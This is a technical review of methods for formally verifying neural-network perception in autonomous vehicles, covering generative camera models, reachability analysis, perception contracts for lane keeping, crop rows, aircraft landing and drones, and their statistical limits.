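A network can learn to produce images that nobody can describe with geometry. Katz, Corso and colleagues trained one for an aircraft taxiing along a runway at 5 metres per second in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021). They used a conditional generative adversarial network (cGAN), which consists of two competing networks. The generator produces an image for a given state, and the discriminator learns to distinguish generated images from those in the training set.

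The training set contained 10,000 images from the flight simulator X-Plane 11, all from one 200-metre stretch of runway. Each image had 8 by 16 grey pixels, the input size of the perception network under test. The generator received the cross-track error, the heading error and two latent variables, which are extra inputs with no assigned meaning. Katz and colleagues intended the latent variables to capture differences along the runway, such as how much of a centre-line dash is visible. Most verifiers can't handle the type of generator that makes the best images, so they trained a simpler one, with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, to imitate it.

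Joining the generator to the perception network gives a network with four inputs instead of 128. Katz and colleagues divided the range of positions and headings into a grid of 128 by 128 cells. For each cell, a verifier found the smallest and largest steering angles that could result from any state in the cell and any allowed latent values. The motion model converts these angles into a rectangle of possible next states, and every cell that the rectangle touches counts as reachable. Repeating this gives a reachable set for each time step, which contains every state the aircraft can be in at that step and usually some that it can't.

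The aircraft provably stays on the runway from any position on it if its heading error is reasonably small. The analysis is inconclusive for some cells near the edge where the aircraft points outwards and probably has no time to turn. If the aircraft starts within 10 metres of the centre line with a heading error of up to 10 degrees, it reaches a small region around the centre within 16 seconds and stays there.

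Other researchers have since used generators to design controllers as well as to check them. *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees* (2025) describes controllers for landing in simulation and for lane following in simulation and on a physical vehicle.

### Larger images and longer runs

Reachable sets that are too large can make a safe system look unsafe. Cai and colleagues give two reasons why the sets in the taxiing analysis are too large. That analysis combines the largest heading in a cell with the largest steering angle, even if the network never gives that command at that heading. It also rounds the result up to whole cells after every step. Cai and colleagues keep the link between state and command by analysing the motion model together with the networks. They also chain two or three control cycles into one larger network to round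 less often.

For taxiing, the set in which the aircraft finally settles contains 661 cells with the older method, 383 with the improved one-step analysis and 240 with the two-step analysis. On a grid half as fine, only the two-step analysis could prove that the aircraft stays on the runway. But analyzing all cells took 3,955 hours of computing with two steps, compared with 51 hours with one.

Their other example is a car that must brake before it hits a stopped vehicle. The images have 32 by 32 pixels. One version uses grey images and a convolutional network, the usual type for image processing. The other uses colour images and adds transformer layers. Cai and colleagues divided the range of distances and speeds into 10,000 cells. They also ran 5,000 simulations from each cell to find unsafe cells.

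| Network and control rate | Unsafe in simulation | Proved safe, 1 step | Proved safe, 2 steps | Proved safe, 3 steps | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, 20 Hz | 3,463 | 0 | 384 | 2,669 | 3,868 |
| Convolutional, 10 Hz | 3,521 | 390 | 2,892 | 5,739 | 740 |
| Convolutional, 5 Hz | 3,617 | 2,859 | 5,883 | 6,035 | 348 |
| Transformer, 10 Hz | 3,517 | 390 | 2,890 | 5,707 | 776 |

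At 20 Hz, one-step analysis can't prove that even a nearly stationary car 60 metres from the obstacle is safe. The car moves much less than the width of a cell in a twentieth of a second, but because the analysis rounds to whole cells, the car can advance by a full cell at each step until it appears to reach the obstacle. Lowering the control rate makes the controller slightly worse but lets the verifier prove more about it, because the car moves further between commands and the rounding matters less.

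Three-step analysis took 374 hours for the convolutional network at 10 Hz and 3,609 hours for the transformer. Cai and colleagues warn that the time could grow exponentially with more than two state variables.

Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, report settling every state of an emergency-braking benchmark with a cGAN as the camera model. The best earlier verifier had left 38% of the states undecided, about the same share as Cai and colleagues left at 20 Hz. For a colour version of the benchmark, Akinwande and colleagues replaced the cGAN with a world model, a learned model that uses operations verifiers handle well and latent variables with a physical meaning, and settled over 80% of the states. The world model also reproduced unseen images more faithfully than cGANs with up to 130 times as many parameters,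 so a camera model can be easier to verify without being less accurate.

### Whether the generator matches the camera

In *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025) write that the validity of generative models as stand-ins for the real environment "remains in question" and that geometric models miss effects such as reflected laser beams. Santa Cruz and Shoukry had already objected that researchers only test learned models of perception on samples. Their own model is exact for an ideal camera and an ideal runway, but researchers still have to use samples to test how closely a real runway matches it.

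Researchers who use generators accept that a proof about a generator doesn't guarantee safety in the real world. Cai and colleagues say this about their cGAN, but argue that the method goes beyond simulations and tests. It replaces a requirement on all images of a car 5 metres ahead, which nobody can formalise, with one on all such images that a particular generator can produce. The assumption that the generator represents the real camera is then explicit, and researchers can compare the generator with data.

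Katz and colleagues tried to measure how well the generator matches the training images by computing, for each one, the closest image the generator can produce for the same state. The distance between two images is the square root of the summed squared differences between their pixels, so changing one pixel from black to white gives a distance of 1. The generator's recall is the share of training images that are within a chosen distance of their closest generated image. This measure exposed a flaw in a second generator, which produced only views of the gaps between the centre-line dashes.

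Recall is limited evidence of safety. Katz and colleagues expected few exact matches, so the assumption that the generator covers every real image is not literally true. A network can also give very different outputs for two images that are close together, as adversarial examples show. One remedy is to prove safety for all images within some distance of a generated one, and Katz and colleagues leave combining generated variation with pixel noise to future work. The comparison images also came from the same stretch of simulated runway as the training data, so recall on them doesn't measure how well the generator represents a real camera, another airport or rain.

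Comparing outputs is more relevant to safety. Katz and colleagues found that the network's estimates had similar errors on simulator images and generated ones, and that the two runs in each of nine simulated pairs followed similar paths. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) trains the camera model for this kind of similarity, so the model has to match the camera only in the features that the controller responds to, not pixel by pixel.

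A proof can also cover much less than the generator can produce. Katz and colleagues cut the range of each of the two latent variables from ±1 to ±0.8, leaving 64% of the original square, because the generator often made flawed images near the ends. In the braking example, Cai and colleagues allow four latent variables to vary by only ±0.01, although their generator takes values from a standard normal distribution. A random draw from that distribution would put all four within those limits about four times in a billion. The proof therefore covers hardly more than one picture for each distance, with very little variation in how the other car or the road looks.

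### Comparison with an assumed error bound

A camera model also defines a perception contract. For each state x, let M(x) be the set of the network's outputs h(ŝ(x, ℓ)) over all allowed values of ℓ. If the real percept always lies in M(x) and the controller preserves an invariant for every percept in M(x), the induction proof from the previous section applies, even if the generated images look nothing like real ones. Both approaches can therefore rely on conformance tests.

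A contract derived from the safety requirement can allow as much error as safety permits, which was 9.5 metres at the centre line in the one-dimensional example. A contract derived from a generator contains only the outputs that the generator's images cause, which are perhaps a few centimetres apart. Real percepts can easily fall outside this range without endangering the vehicle, so a failed test is weak evidence that the vehicle is unsafe.

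When developers retrain the perception network, a contract based on the controller and motion model stays valid, and they only have to repeat the tests. With a camera model, they also have to repeat the proof, which took thousands of hours for the transformer.

A camera model is more useful for networks that turn images directly into commands, like the landing controller in *NNLander-VeriF*. Such a network outputs no distance or angle to compare with the ground truth, so there is no perception error to bound. A verifier can still compute which commands the network gives for the modelled images.

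## Contracts learned from simulated images for lane keeping and crop rows

Hsieh and colleagues base their contracts on both the errors that a particular network makes and the amount of error the controller can tolerate. They use labelled images to find where the network's estimates tend to lie, and they analyse the controller and the motion model to determine how far the estimates can safely deviate from there. A contract derived from the safety requirement alone does not account for the network's particular errors, while one derived from a camera model does not account for the controller's tolerance.

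### A ball for each cell

The method first divides the vehicle's states into cells. One cell might hold all states in which a car is 0.9 to 1.2 metres to the left of the centre line and turned 12 to 15 degrees to the left. For each cell, developers need images with known ground truth, from a simulator or from a vehicle with an accurate positioning system. They run the network on these images and use linear regression to find the matrix A and vector b for which

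A·m*(x) + b

comes closest to the network's estimates. A perfect network would give m*(x) itself. Real networks have biases that differ from cell to cell, and the regression captures them.

The contract for the cell is a ball around this average:

M(x) = {z : ‖z − (A·m*(x) + b)‖ ≤ r}.

To find the radius r, an optimisation program called Gurobi searches all states in the cell and all possible percepts for the percept closest to the centre of the ball that breaks the invariant. The method subtracts Gurobi's possible error from that distance and sets r just below the result. If Gurobi proves that no percept can break the invariant, r is infinite.

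The images therefore determine only the centre of the ball, and the safety requirement determines its radius. For example, the one-dimensional vehicle from the earlier proofs tolerates readings from 5y − 9.5 to 5y + 9.5 metres at offset y. Suppose that in the cell from y = 1.5 to y = 2 the regression gives an average reading of 0.9y + 0.1. At y = 2 the average is 1.9 metres and the lowest safe reading is 0.5 metres, which leaves a gap of 1.4 metres. The gap is wider everywhere else in the cell, so the radius is 1.4 metres. The radius is the same whether the sampled readings scatter around the average by ten centimetres or by three metres, but with the larger scatter many of them fall outside the ball. If the regression gives 0.7y − 1 instead, the average reading at y = 2 is 0.4 metres, which is unsafe, so the contract for the cell is empty.

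Gurobi works with formulas, but the vehicle runs code, which can differ from the formulas. For example, the steering rule contains arctan(K·d/v), which programmers usually write in C with atan2 to avoid dividing by zero. Hsieh and colleagues therefore translate the contract into a C function that returns an arbitrary percept from the ball, and connect it to C versions of the steering rule and the motion model. CBMC, a verifier for C programs, confirmed without using the perception network that the invariant holds for every percept the function can return.

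Hsieh and colleagues separately measure how often the network satisfies the contract. They collect new images for each cell and calculate the fraction of the network's estimates that fall inside the ball. This fraction is the contract's empirical precision in that cell.

### Precision maps for lane keeping

The first experiment used LaneNet and the Stanley controller on a Polaris GEM e2, a small electric car, simulated in Gazebo. The car drives at 2.8 metres per second in a lane 4 metres wide and receives a new steering command every tenth of a second. The images show roads with two, four and six lanes, by day and at dawn. They cover positions up to 1.2 metres either side of the centre line and headings up to 15 degrees either way.

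Hsieh and colleagues split the positions into 8 ranges and the headings into 5, 10 or 20, which gives 40, 80 or 160 cells. Computing a contract took 7 to 10 seconds per cell, and less than 23 minutes for the finest grid. For the invariant they define a tracking error

V(d, ψ) = √(d² + ψ²),

with d in metres and ψ in radians, and require that V never increases from one step to the next.

They tested each cell with at least 300 images. With 90% confidence, the true precision is then at most 6.2 percentage points below the measured precision, as long as new images come from the same distribution. They map precision by distance and heading, and in the finest grid it exceeds 90% in several cells. Finer grids give higher precision because a straight line fits the network's behaviour more closely over a small range of states, and because the worst state in a cell, which limits the radius for the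 whole cell, affects fewer others. Precision also rises when the test images show only the two-lane road, because the network's estimates then vary less.

Every map has pale areas in the corners and around the centre. In the corners, the car is far to one side and points further outwards, so an estimate that understates this deviation lets it drift towards the edge. At the centre, the car is in the middle of the lane and parallel to it.

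A precision above 90% in a cell doesn't show that the system is safe there. Hsieh and colleagues draw that conclusion in their introduction, reasoning that the contract in such a cell probably contains everything the network can output. But at ten images per second, a precision of 90% means that an estimate falls outside the contract about once a second. Many of these estimates may be harmless, since a ball leaves out many safe percepts, but the proof doesn't cover them. Later in the paper, they warn against reading precision as a probability that the system is safe. They sampled states and conditions uniformly, and nobody knows how that distribution relates to the one on a real road.

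They also simulated the car with the contract in place of LaneNet, using the coarsest grid and picking a random percept from the ball at each step. They ran 50 three-second simulations, starting 0.6 to 0.9 metres from the centre line and within 3 degrees of its direction, and repeated them with LaneNet and with perfect perception. The average tracking error with the contract was close to the error with LaneNet, and both differed from the error with perfect perception. So the contract describes LaneNet's typical behaviour well. But these averages are weak evidence about rare large errors, because the runs were short and started away from the worst corners.

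### Why precision collapses at the lane centre

The contract fails where the car is safest because of the invariant. When the car is exactly on the centre line and parallel to it, V is zero and has to stay zero. Any steering then breaks the invariant, so the only safe percepts are those that lead to a steering angle of exactly zero. Every ball with a positive radius also contains percepts that lead to other angles, so the radius for a cell that touches this state is zero, however accurate the network is. In neighbouring cells, either the radius is tiny or the contract is empty because the network's average bias alone breaks the invariant.

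*Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception* (Hsieh, Joshi and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the work, attributes the failure to the control and not to the network. A controller whose readings have limited resolution can bring a system close to its target but can't hold it exactly there, so it can't meet a requirement that the error measure V never increase. Hsieh and colleagues also changed V while keeping the same network, and the pale patch moved to wherever V was zero, which is good evidence for this explanation. If V counts only the distance from the centre line, the patch becomes a band along the line. If V is |ψ + arctan(K·d/v)|, the band runs diagonally through the states where the two terms cancel.

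Hsieh and colleagues reply that the failure matters little because a car that is centred and aligned with its lane is in no danger. The car is safe there, but the proof requires the invariant to hold in every state the car visits. The controller steers the car towards these states, and once it reaches them, the proof no longer covers its next step.

Their other answer is to relax the invariant. They require only that V never exceeds 1.27, rather than that it keeps falling. They derived this limit by hand for the car with perfect perception. All the starting states have a V of at most 1.23, and a car with V below 1.27 is well inside its lane. With this invariant, the pale patch at the centre disappears. The corners stay pale, and Hsieh and colleagues regard those states as truly unsafe.

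The relaxed maps contain much less information about LaneNet, though. The car travels 0.28 metres in one step, so with the paper's constants, a car within 0.9 metres of the centre line and within 15 degrees of its direction can't exceed V = 1.27 in one step, whatever the steering command. Every percept is therefore safe in these cells, which make up three quarters of the map, and even a network that output random numbers would have 100% precision there. As with the one-dimensional vehicle, the network's accuracy matters only near the edge of the permitted range.

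The relaxed invariant also leaves a gap in the proof. Because V gives a radian the same weight as a metre, a limit of 1.27 on V allows a car on the centre line to point 73 degrees away from the road's direction, but the cells stop at 15 degrees. An estimate that satisfies the contract can turn the car from 15 to 20 degrees in one step, to a heading with no contract and no images to test one. To close the gap, developers would have to add cells for larger headings or use an invariant that limits the heading more tightly.

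More cells are practical for lane keeping, which *Refining Perception Contracts* (2023) describes as a 3-dimensional system with relatively simple dynamics. But the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of values in the percept, so Hsieh and colleagues also tried dividing the states into four quadrants and eight levels of V. The number of levels need not grow with the number of values in the percept. The resulting maps had the same pale areas.

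### Crop rows

The second experiment replaced every component with those of CropFollow, a navigation system for a small robot that drives between rows of crops, under the leaves. An 18-layer network estimates the robot's distance from an imaginary line midway between the rows and its angle to that line. The robot steers by skidding instead of turning its wheels, so the controller sets its turning speed. The rows are 0.76 metres apart, so the robot hits the plants if it is more than 0.38 metres off the line. If it turns more than 30 degrees away from the line, the network's output becomes very inaccurate and the robot may be unable to recover.

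The simulated images show maize at three stages of growth and tobacco at two. Hsieh and colleagues used grids of 25, 100 and 400 cells, which cover distances up to 0.228 metres and headings up to 30 degrees. The precision maps have the same features as those for the car: a pale band where the tracking error is zero, pale corners where the robot is off to one side and points outwards, and higher precision in finer grids. The pale band appears even with a different network, vehicle and camera view, which supports the explanation for it. The experiment also suggests that the method doesn't depend on a particular network, but it provides no evidence about real fields.

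### Learning a formula from counterexamples

A ball fits many sets of safe percepts poorly. In the one-dimensional example, safe readings at y = 2 run from 0.5 to 19.5 metres, but the ball around 1.9 covers only 0.5 to 3.3, because it must extend equally far in both directions. Astorga and colleagues replace the balls with logical formulas, which can describe irregular shapes. They also require the contract for each region of states to include every safe sampled estimate, which the earlier method does not.

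They start with pairs of true values and estimates from labelled images. For each pair, Gurobi checks whether the controller, acting on the estimate, keeps the invariant in every state that has this true value. The pair is positive if so and negative if not. The search for a contract then proceeds in rounds:

1. A learning algorithm builds a decision tree, which is a series of yes-or-no questions that sorts all the pairs collected so far into positive and negative without a single mistake. The questions compare sums and differences of the true and estimated values with constants. The tree is the proposed contract.
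2. Gurobi searches for a pair that the tree accepts even though it would break the invariant.
3. If Gurobi finds one, the algorithm adds it to the collection as a negative pair and builds a new tree. If there is none, the tree is a valid contract.

One of the resulting contracts applies to a car that is 0.6 to 1.2 metres to the left of the centre line and turned towards it by 0.10 to 0.16 radians (about 6 to 9 degrees):

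if y + θ + d + ψ ≥ 0.163, then y + θ − ψ ≥ 0.859 and y + θ + d + ψ < 0.415; otherwise θ + ψ < 0.132.

A perfect network reports d = −y and ψ = −θ, so y + d is the error in distance and θ + ψ is the error in heading. If the two errors add up to less than 0.163, the contract requires only that the heading error is below 0.132 radians. The errors have no lower limit, because negative errors make the car steer harder towards the centre, and the steering limit caps the effect. The contract allows larger positive errors only if the car is far enough to the left or the reported heading makes it steer to the right.

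The formula also has odd consequences. Suppose the car is pointing 0.13 radians towards the centre, and the network reports the heading correctly but places the car 0.2 metres too close to the centre line. The contract accepts this report when the car is 1.2 metres from the line but rejects it at 0.9 metres. Under the paper's motion model, the report is harmless at 0.9 metres too, since the car still moves towards the centre. But no positive pair in the training data was like this, so the learning algorithm did not have to include it. Astorga and colleagues doubt that people could write such contracts by hand, although people can read them.

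If the sampled estimates are all safe, the list of sampled pairs is already a contract that includes them and keeps the system safe, because Gurobi has checked each pair. The search adds a short formula that also covers unsampled pairs. This formula is a conjecture about how the network behaves on other images, and as with any perception contract, only tests can provide evidence that the network conforms to it.

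The safety proof also has a gap. Gurobi approximates trigonometric functions and has limited numerical accuracy, so it sometimes returns a counterexample that the contract already excludes. A second solver, Z3, detects these false counterexamples. If Gurobi finds no other kind, the program accepts the contract as safe, although Astorga and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't technically proved it.

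### How often the search succeeds

The car dataset has 24,144 pairs, divided into 40 regions, from the same kinds of road and light as in the earlier experiment. The crop-row robot dataset has 7,733 pairs in 25 regions. Astorga and colleagues call a region safe if every training estimate in it keeps the invariant, and unsafe otherwise. In unsafe regions, the contract has to include only the positive pairs.

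They compare a strict invariant, under which V may never increase, with a relaxed one, under which V may increase as long as it stays below 1. They also compare two sets of features for the decision tree. The first has only two features, the errors in distance and heading. The second has four, the true and estimated values of both, so the permitted error can vary within a region.

| System and invariant | Features | Safe regions solved | Unsafe regions solved | Average time per safe region | Average paths through the tree, safe regions |
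|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car at 2.8 m/s, strict | 2 | 18 of 22 | 13 of 18 | 577 s | 4.4 |
| Car at 2.8 m/s, strict | 4 | 19 of 22 | 12 of 18 | 1,035 s | 2.5 |
| Car at 2.8 m/s, relaxed | 2 | 30 of 30 | 8 of 10 | 72 s | 1.8 |
| Car at 2.8 m/s, relaxed | 4 | 26 of 30 | 7 of 10 | 97 s | 1.4 |
| Car at 2.5 to 3.0 m/s, relaxed | 2 | 28 of 30 | 8 of 10 | 252 s | 1.7 |
| Car at 2.5 to 3.0 m/s, relaxed | 4 | 30 of 30 | 10 of 10 | 321 s | 1.8 |
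| Crop-row robot, relaxed | 2 | 14 of 14 | 4 of 11 | 4.6 s | 1.1 |
| Crop-row robot, relaxed | 4 | 14 of 14 | 11 of 11 | 3.4 s | 1.0 |

The relaxed invariant makes the search much faster and the contracts simpler. Most searches took no more than a few dozen rounds, but the longest took 141. The paper's text claims success in all 30 safe regions with four features at constant speed as well, but its figures give 26.

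The relaxed invariant also makes many of the regions trivial. The example contract covers a region 0.6 metres wide. If all 40 regions are that wide, half of them lie within 0.6 metres of the centre line. The car moves at most 15 centimetres in each time step of a twentieth of a second, so no steering command can push V above 1 in one step from anywhere in those 20 regions. The safety of only about 10 of the 30 safe regions therefore depends on the network's output.

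The 10 unsafe regions are a more serious problem for the guarantee. Astorga and colleagues write that the car with LaneNet is not safe. When the car is near the edge of the road and facing away from the centre, the network often fails and the controller drives the car off the road. Some of the training images already show this. The search still produces a contract in these regions, but the network is known to violate it, so the safety theorem can't apply to a car that might enter them.

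On comparable lane data, the earlier method with balls took 5 seconds per region, while the decision trees took 94 to 98. The ball contracts included on average 95% of the positive training pairs in safe regions and 51% in unsafe ones, but none in the worst region. The decision trees included nearly all of these pairs wherever the search succeeded.

### Images from later runs

Astorga and colleagues tested the contracts on new images by recording 800 20-second runs of the simulated car and 400 10-second runs of the simulated crop-row robot. This gave at least 320,000 pairs for the car and at least 80,000 for the robot. For each pair, they checked whether the contract's verdict matched the label, meaning that it accepted an estimate that keeps the invariant or rejected one that breaks it.

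For the car with the relaxed invariant, the verdicts were correct for 99.9% of the pairs in safe regions, and for 80% (two features) or 89% (four features) in unsafe ones. With the strict invariant, they were correct for about 91% in safe regions, but with four features this dropped to 54% in unsafe ones. For the robot, they were correct for 100% in safe regions and 83% or 99% in unsafe ones. The robot drove at 0.2 metres per second in these experiments, a fifth of its speed in the earlier ones, so it moved one centimetre between commands and a bad estimate had little effect before the next one arrived.

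Astorga and colleagues call this figure precision, but it differs from the empirical precision of the earlier paper. A verdict counts as correct when the contract rejects a dangerous estimate, even though the network violated the contract by giving that estimate. If every estimate were dangerous, a contract that rejected them all would score 100%. Apart from numerical errors, a contract accepts only estimates that keep the invariant, so the incorrect verdicts are rejections of harmless estimates. The figure therefore measures whether the contract is too strict. It comes close to measuring conformance only in regions where the network rarely gives a dangerous estimate.

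The pairs also provide less evidence than their number suggests. Successive images in a run are about 14 centimetres apart along the road and show almost the same scene, so an error on one image is likely to recur on the next. Because the controller steers the car towards the centre, most images in a 20-second run probably come from the states where any estimate is safe.

In a separate comparison that is more informative about new conditions, Astorga and colleagues trained contracts on images of one type of road and tested them on images of three, with positions and headings drawn uniformly. The verdicts were still correct for 99.9% of the pairs in safe regions on average, and for about 99% in the worst safe region. The contracts therefore carry over to roads of a different colour and texture in the same simulator. The test did not include rain, worn paint or real cameras.

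### Checking a run against the contract

Developers can also use a contract to monitor test drives. Because a contract covers every state with the same true distance and heading, it can reveal even an error that happened to do no harm during the drive. The usual check, whether the vehicle stayed safe or within the invariant, shows only what happened at the speed and on the road surface of that drive.

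Astorga and colleagues give an example from a three-lane road. The car is in the rightmost lane, close to the middle lane and pointing towards it. LaneNet detects only two lanes and places the car in the left one, so the controller keeps the car's current heading when it should steer right. At low speed, the invariant still holds after the next step, so a monitor that checks only the invariant reports no problem. At a higher speed, the same estimate breaks the invariant, and the contract rejects the estimate at both speeds.

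The stricter check covers only the variation that the motion model includes. In the experiments at a constant 2.8 metres per second, the true distance and heading determine everything that affects the next step, so the contract has no other speeds to account for. The contracts for variable speed cover 2.5 to 3.0 metres per second. Astorga and colleagues also mention wet roads, but the motion model in their experiments doesn't let the car skid, so these contracts guarantee nothing about wet roads. The contracts also reject some harmless estimates, such as the one at 0.9 metres in the example above, so a rejection doesn't prove danger.

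Evaluating a contract takes about 3 milliseconds, fast enough for use while the vehicle is driving. But the check needs the true distance and heading as well as the estimates. Astorga and colleagues therefore propose using it at test sites with extra position sensors, and Miao and colleagues rule it out as a monitor in ordinary operation.

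## Contracts for automated landing and for correcting estimates in operation

The lane-keeping and crop-row contracts cover fixed sets of roads, plants and lighting. If the network fails in some of those conditions, the proof fails for all of them. *Refining Perception Contracts* presents an algorithm from Mitra's group that also searches for conditions in which a proof is possible. The group applied it to a landing aircraft with 6 state variables and a racing drone with 12.

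### Splitting states and removing conditions

Hsieh and colleagues let the safety requirement set the size of each ball, then measured how many estimates fell inside. The new algorithm reverses this order and fits the balls to the data before considering safety. Developers first choose the share of estimates that the contract should contain, say 90%. Ordinary regression gives the centre of the ball for each state, and quantile regression gives a radius that covers the chosen share of the sampled estimates. A reachability program then computes every state the vehicle could reach if perception returned any percept in the ball, and compares the result with the region permitted at each time step.

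If the reachable set stays inside the permitted region throughout, the proof is complete. If at some step the whole set lies outside, the algorithm reports a counterexample. If the set is only partly inside, the algorithm splits the set of starting states in two, removes some of the conditions, learns a new contract for the remaining conditions, and tries again. Smaller starting sets give tighter reachable sets, and removing the conditions with the largest perception errors shrinks the balls.

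For example, the one-dimensional vehicle from the earlier proofs tolerates an error of up to 1.5 metres in every state. Suppose 90% of its errors over the whole day are below 3 metres, but 90% of those around noon are below 1.2 metres. A contract for the whole day fails the check and a contract for noon passes, so the algorithm drops the morning and evening.

Developers have to name one nominal condition in which the system works from at least one starting state, and the algorithm never removes that condition. Mitra's group proves that the search always ends in a proof or a counterexample, but only under two strong assumptions: every estimate conforms to the contract, and the contract approaches the network's actual output as the conditions approach the nominal one. The group tested the second assumption on 80,000 landing images and found that the contract after six rounds of removal lay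 inside the contract after three, which lay inside the original.

### Landing an aircraft

The simulated aircraft starts 2.3 kilometres from touchdown at a height of 120 metres and descends at 10 metres per second along a 3-degree slope. A neural network finds known points on the runway in the camera image, and a standard geometric algorithm uses them to calculate the aircraft's position and orientation. The aircraft must stay inside a series of boxes that shrink towards touchdown, and abort the approach if it leaves them.

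Two conditions vary: the intensity of ambient light, from 0.2 to 1.2, and the angle between the runway and a spotlight that represents the sun, from −0.1 to 0.6 radians. The nominal values are 1.0 and 0. The group chose a target conformance of 90% and used Hoeffding's inequality to decide how many images to sample. With probability at least 1 − δ,

true conformance ≥ measured conformance − √(ln(1/δ) / 2n),

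where n is the number of independent samples. A gap of one percentage point with δ = 0.001 requires about 34,500 images, and the group used 40,000.

The proof succeeded after 12 rounds for starting positions in a box 10 metres long, 10 metres wide and 4 metres high. The remaining conditions form an irregular shape, and measured conformance over them was 92.4%. The algorithm removed much of the range of ambient light intensities below 0.6 and above 1.15. It also removed intensities of 0.95 to 1.1 at sun angles of 0.25 to 0.4 radians, where glare hides the runway points. At the same sun angles it kept intensities of 0.4 to 0.6, because sunlight compensates for the weak ambient light. Tests that vary one condition at a time from the nominal values would miss this effect.

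Thirty simulated landings in the remaining conditions all stayed within the boxes. About 98.6% of the estimates in these runs conformed to the contract, and roughly 14 per landing did not. One run left the computed reachable set, which could not have happened if every estimate had conformed. The theorem therefore doesn't cover a typical landing, and the evidence for safety comes from the simulations. With 95% confidence, thirty successes in thirty runs rule out only failure rates above about 10%.

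The 90% figure is also less certain than Hoeffding's inequality suggests, because the inequality applies to a contract that developers fix before they draw the images. Here, the algorithm instead fits the ball to the same images and removes conditions in which the errors are large.

The removed conditions do appear dangerous, since 8 of 10 simulated landings in them left the boxes. For a larger set of starting positions, 30 metres long and 40 metres high, the algorithm found a counterexample instead of a proof, and all 30 simulations from it failed. The motion model does not include wind, and none of these landings involved a real aircraft. According to Quanta Magazine, Boeing planned to test the approach on an experimental aircraft in 2024.

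### A racing drone and a lower target

The drone flies through a series of gates in a photorealistic simulation of the group's laboratory, with adjustable fog and light. A particle filter estimates the drone's position and yaw by keeping many candidate estimates and giving more weight to those that match the camera image.

Because this perception system is very sensitive, the group lowered the target conformance to 70%. After 23 rounds, the proof succeeded for a compact region around clear air and full light, with a measured conformance of 72.4%. The drone stayed within the reachable set in all 20 simulated flights inside this region, and 93.6% of its estimates conformed. Outside the region, the drone broke the requirement in 19 of 20 flights.

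Lowering the target makes the proof easier, because a ball containing 70% of the estimates can be smaller than one containing 90%. At a target near zero, the ball could shrink almost to a point, and the proof would cover little more than the network's average behaviour. The drone's proof leaves out more than a quarter of the sampled estimates, so the flights are again the better evidence. The particle filter also uses earlier images, whereas the theorem assumes that the percept depends only on the present state and conditions. To account for this, the group sampled images along the planned path, so the contract depends on that path.

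### Contracts that guarantee convergence

An aircraft can stay inside a series of boxes without settling onto its planned path. Li, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Lyapunov Perception Contracts for Operating Design Domains*, set out a contract that also guarantees convergence. It uses a Lyapunov function V, which measures how far the system is from a target set. The contract M has to contain the network's output in every state and condition, as before. In addition, V has to fall for every percept that M allows:

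∇V(x) · f(x, z) ≤ −W(x) for all x and all z in M(x).

Here f(x, z) is the rate at which the state changes when the controller acts on percept z, so the left side is the rate of change of V. W is zero in the target set and positive everywhere else. If the condition holds, the system approaches the target set from any starting state, a property called asymptotic stability.

As a vehicle steers towards the centre line, the perception error it can tolerate shrinks. If its offset y changes in continuous time at the rate −k(y + η), where η is the perception error and k is a positive constant, then V = y²/2 changes at the rate −k(y² + yη), which is negative whenever |η| < |y|. The error can be almost 2 metres when the vehicle is 2 metres from the line, but must be less than 10 centimetres when it is 10 centimetres away. If the error bound shrinks in this way, the vehicle converges to the line. Real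 networks are never exact at the target, which is why the strict lane-keeping contracts failed at the lane centre. With a fixed error bound r, the vehicle converges only to a band of width r on either side of the line.

Li and colleagues therefore use a target set in which the aircraft is within 3.6 metres of its planned position. Their V is half the squared position error plus a term for orientation, and the target set contains the states where V ≤ 6.48, which is half of 3.6 squared. V may rise inside this set, but the aircraft can't leave it because V falls everywhere outside.

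The algorithm learns the contract from images with the same two regressions as in the earlier landing work. The verification tool CROWN then divides the states of interest into a grid and bounds the rate of change of V in each cell. If V might rise in any cell outside the target set, the algorithm removes some operating conditions and learns a new contract. The proof holds for the conditions that remain at the end. As before, the theorem requires every estimate to conform to the contract, but the algorithm aims for only a chosen share to do so.

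The proof also guarantees little about how fast the aircraft returns to its planned position. Li and colleagues set W to 0.001 outside the target set, and the approach takes about 230 seconds, so V is certain to fall by only 0.23 in that time. That is enough to bring an aircraft from 3.66 to 3.6 metres from its planned position. V may fall much faster in practice, but stability concerns where the aircraft ends up eventually, and a landing aircraft has to be in the right place by touchdown.

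The light and sun angle in the rendered Gazebo simulator images vary over the same ranges as in the earlier landing experiment. The algorithm found a contract and a matching set of conditions, again irregular in shape, for which the stability proof succeeds.

The algorithm also found a contract and a set of conditions for Google Earth images of Heathrow and O'Hare airports. The adjustable conditions are light intensity, from 0.6 to 1, and the amount of snow, from 0 to 0.4. These images are a harder test of perception than a synthetic scene because they show real runways and their surroundings. But the darkness and snow are alterations to the images, and the aircraft's motion is still simulated.

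### From the percept back to the truth

All these contracts take the true state as an input, so they can't be used to raise an alarm in operation, as the survey *Formal Verification Techniques for Vision-Based Autonomous Systems* (Mitra, Păsăreanu and colleagues, 2025) points out. An inverse contract works in the other direction, from the percept to the true value. In *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications*, Sun, Yang and Mitra (2023) train a network that takes the percept and the vehicle's own state and returns an ellipsoid that probably contains the true value. The training penalises ellipsoids that miss the true value and also large ones, because an ellipsoid that covered everything would always contain the true value but would be useless.

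This was tested on a real quadcopter that had to land on a pad marked with a pattern similar to a QR code. A motion-capture system measured the quadcopter's position, while standard software estimated the pad's position from camera images. Most of the error arose because the camera and the motion-capture system were not synchronised.

The network learned from 5,000 measurements. In new flights, the true position lay outside the ellipsoid in 0.19% of cases. A nonzero rate that low requires more than 500 measurements, but the paper reports about 300 per test. When Sun and colleagues increased the camera's lag by changing a software setting, the error rate rose in steps to 11.05%. The ellipsoids are therefore tight, but valid only for the lag in the training data.

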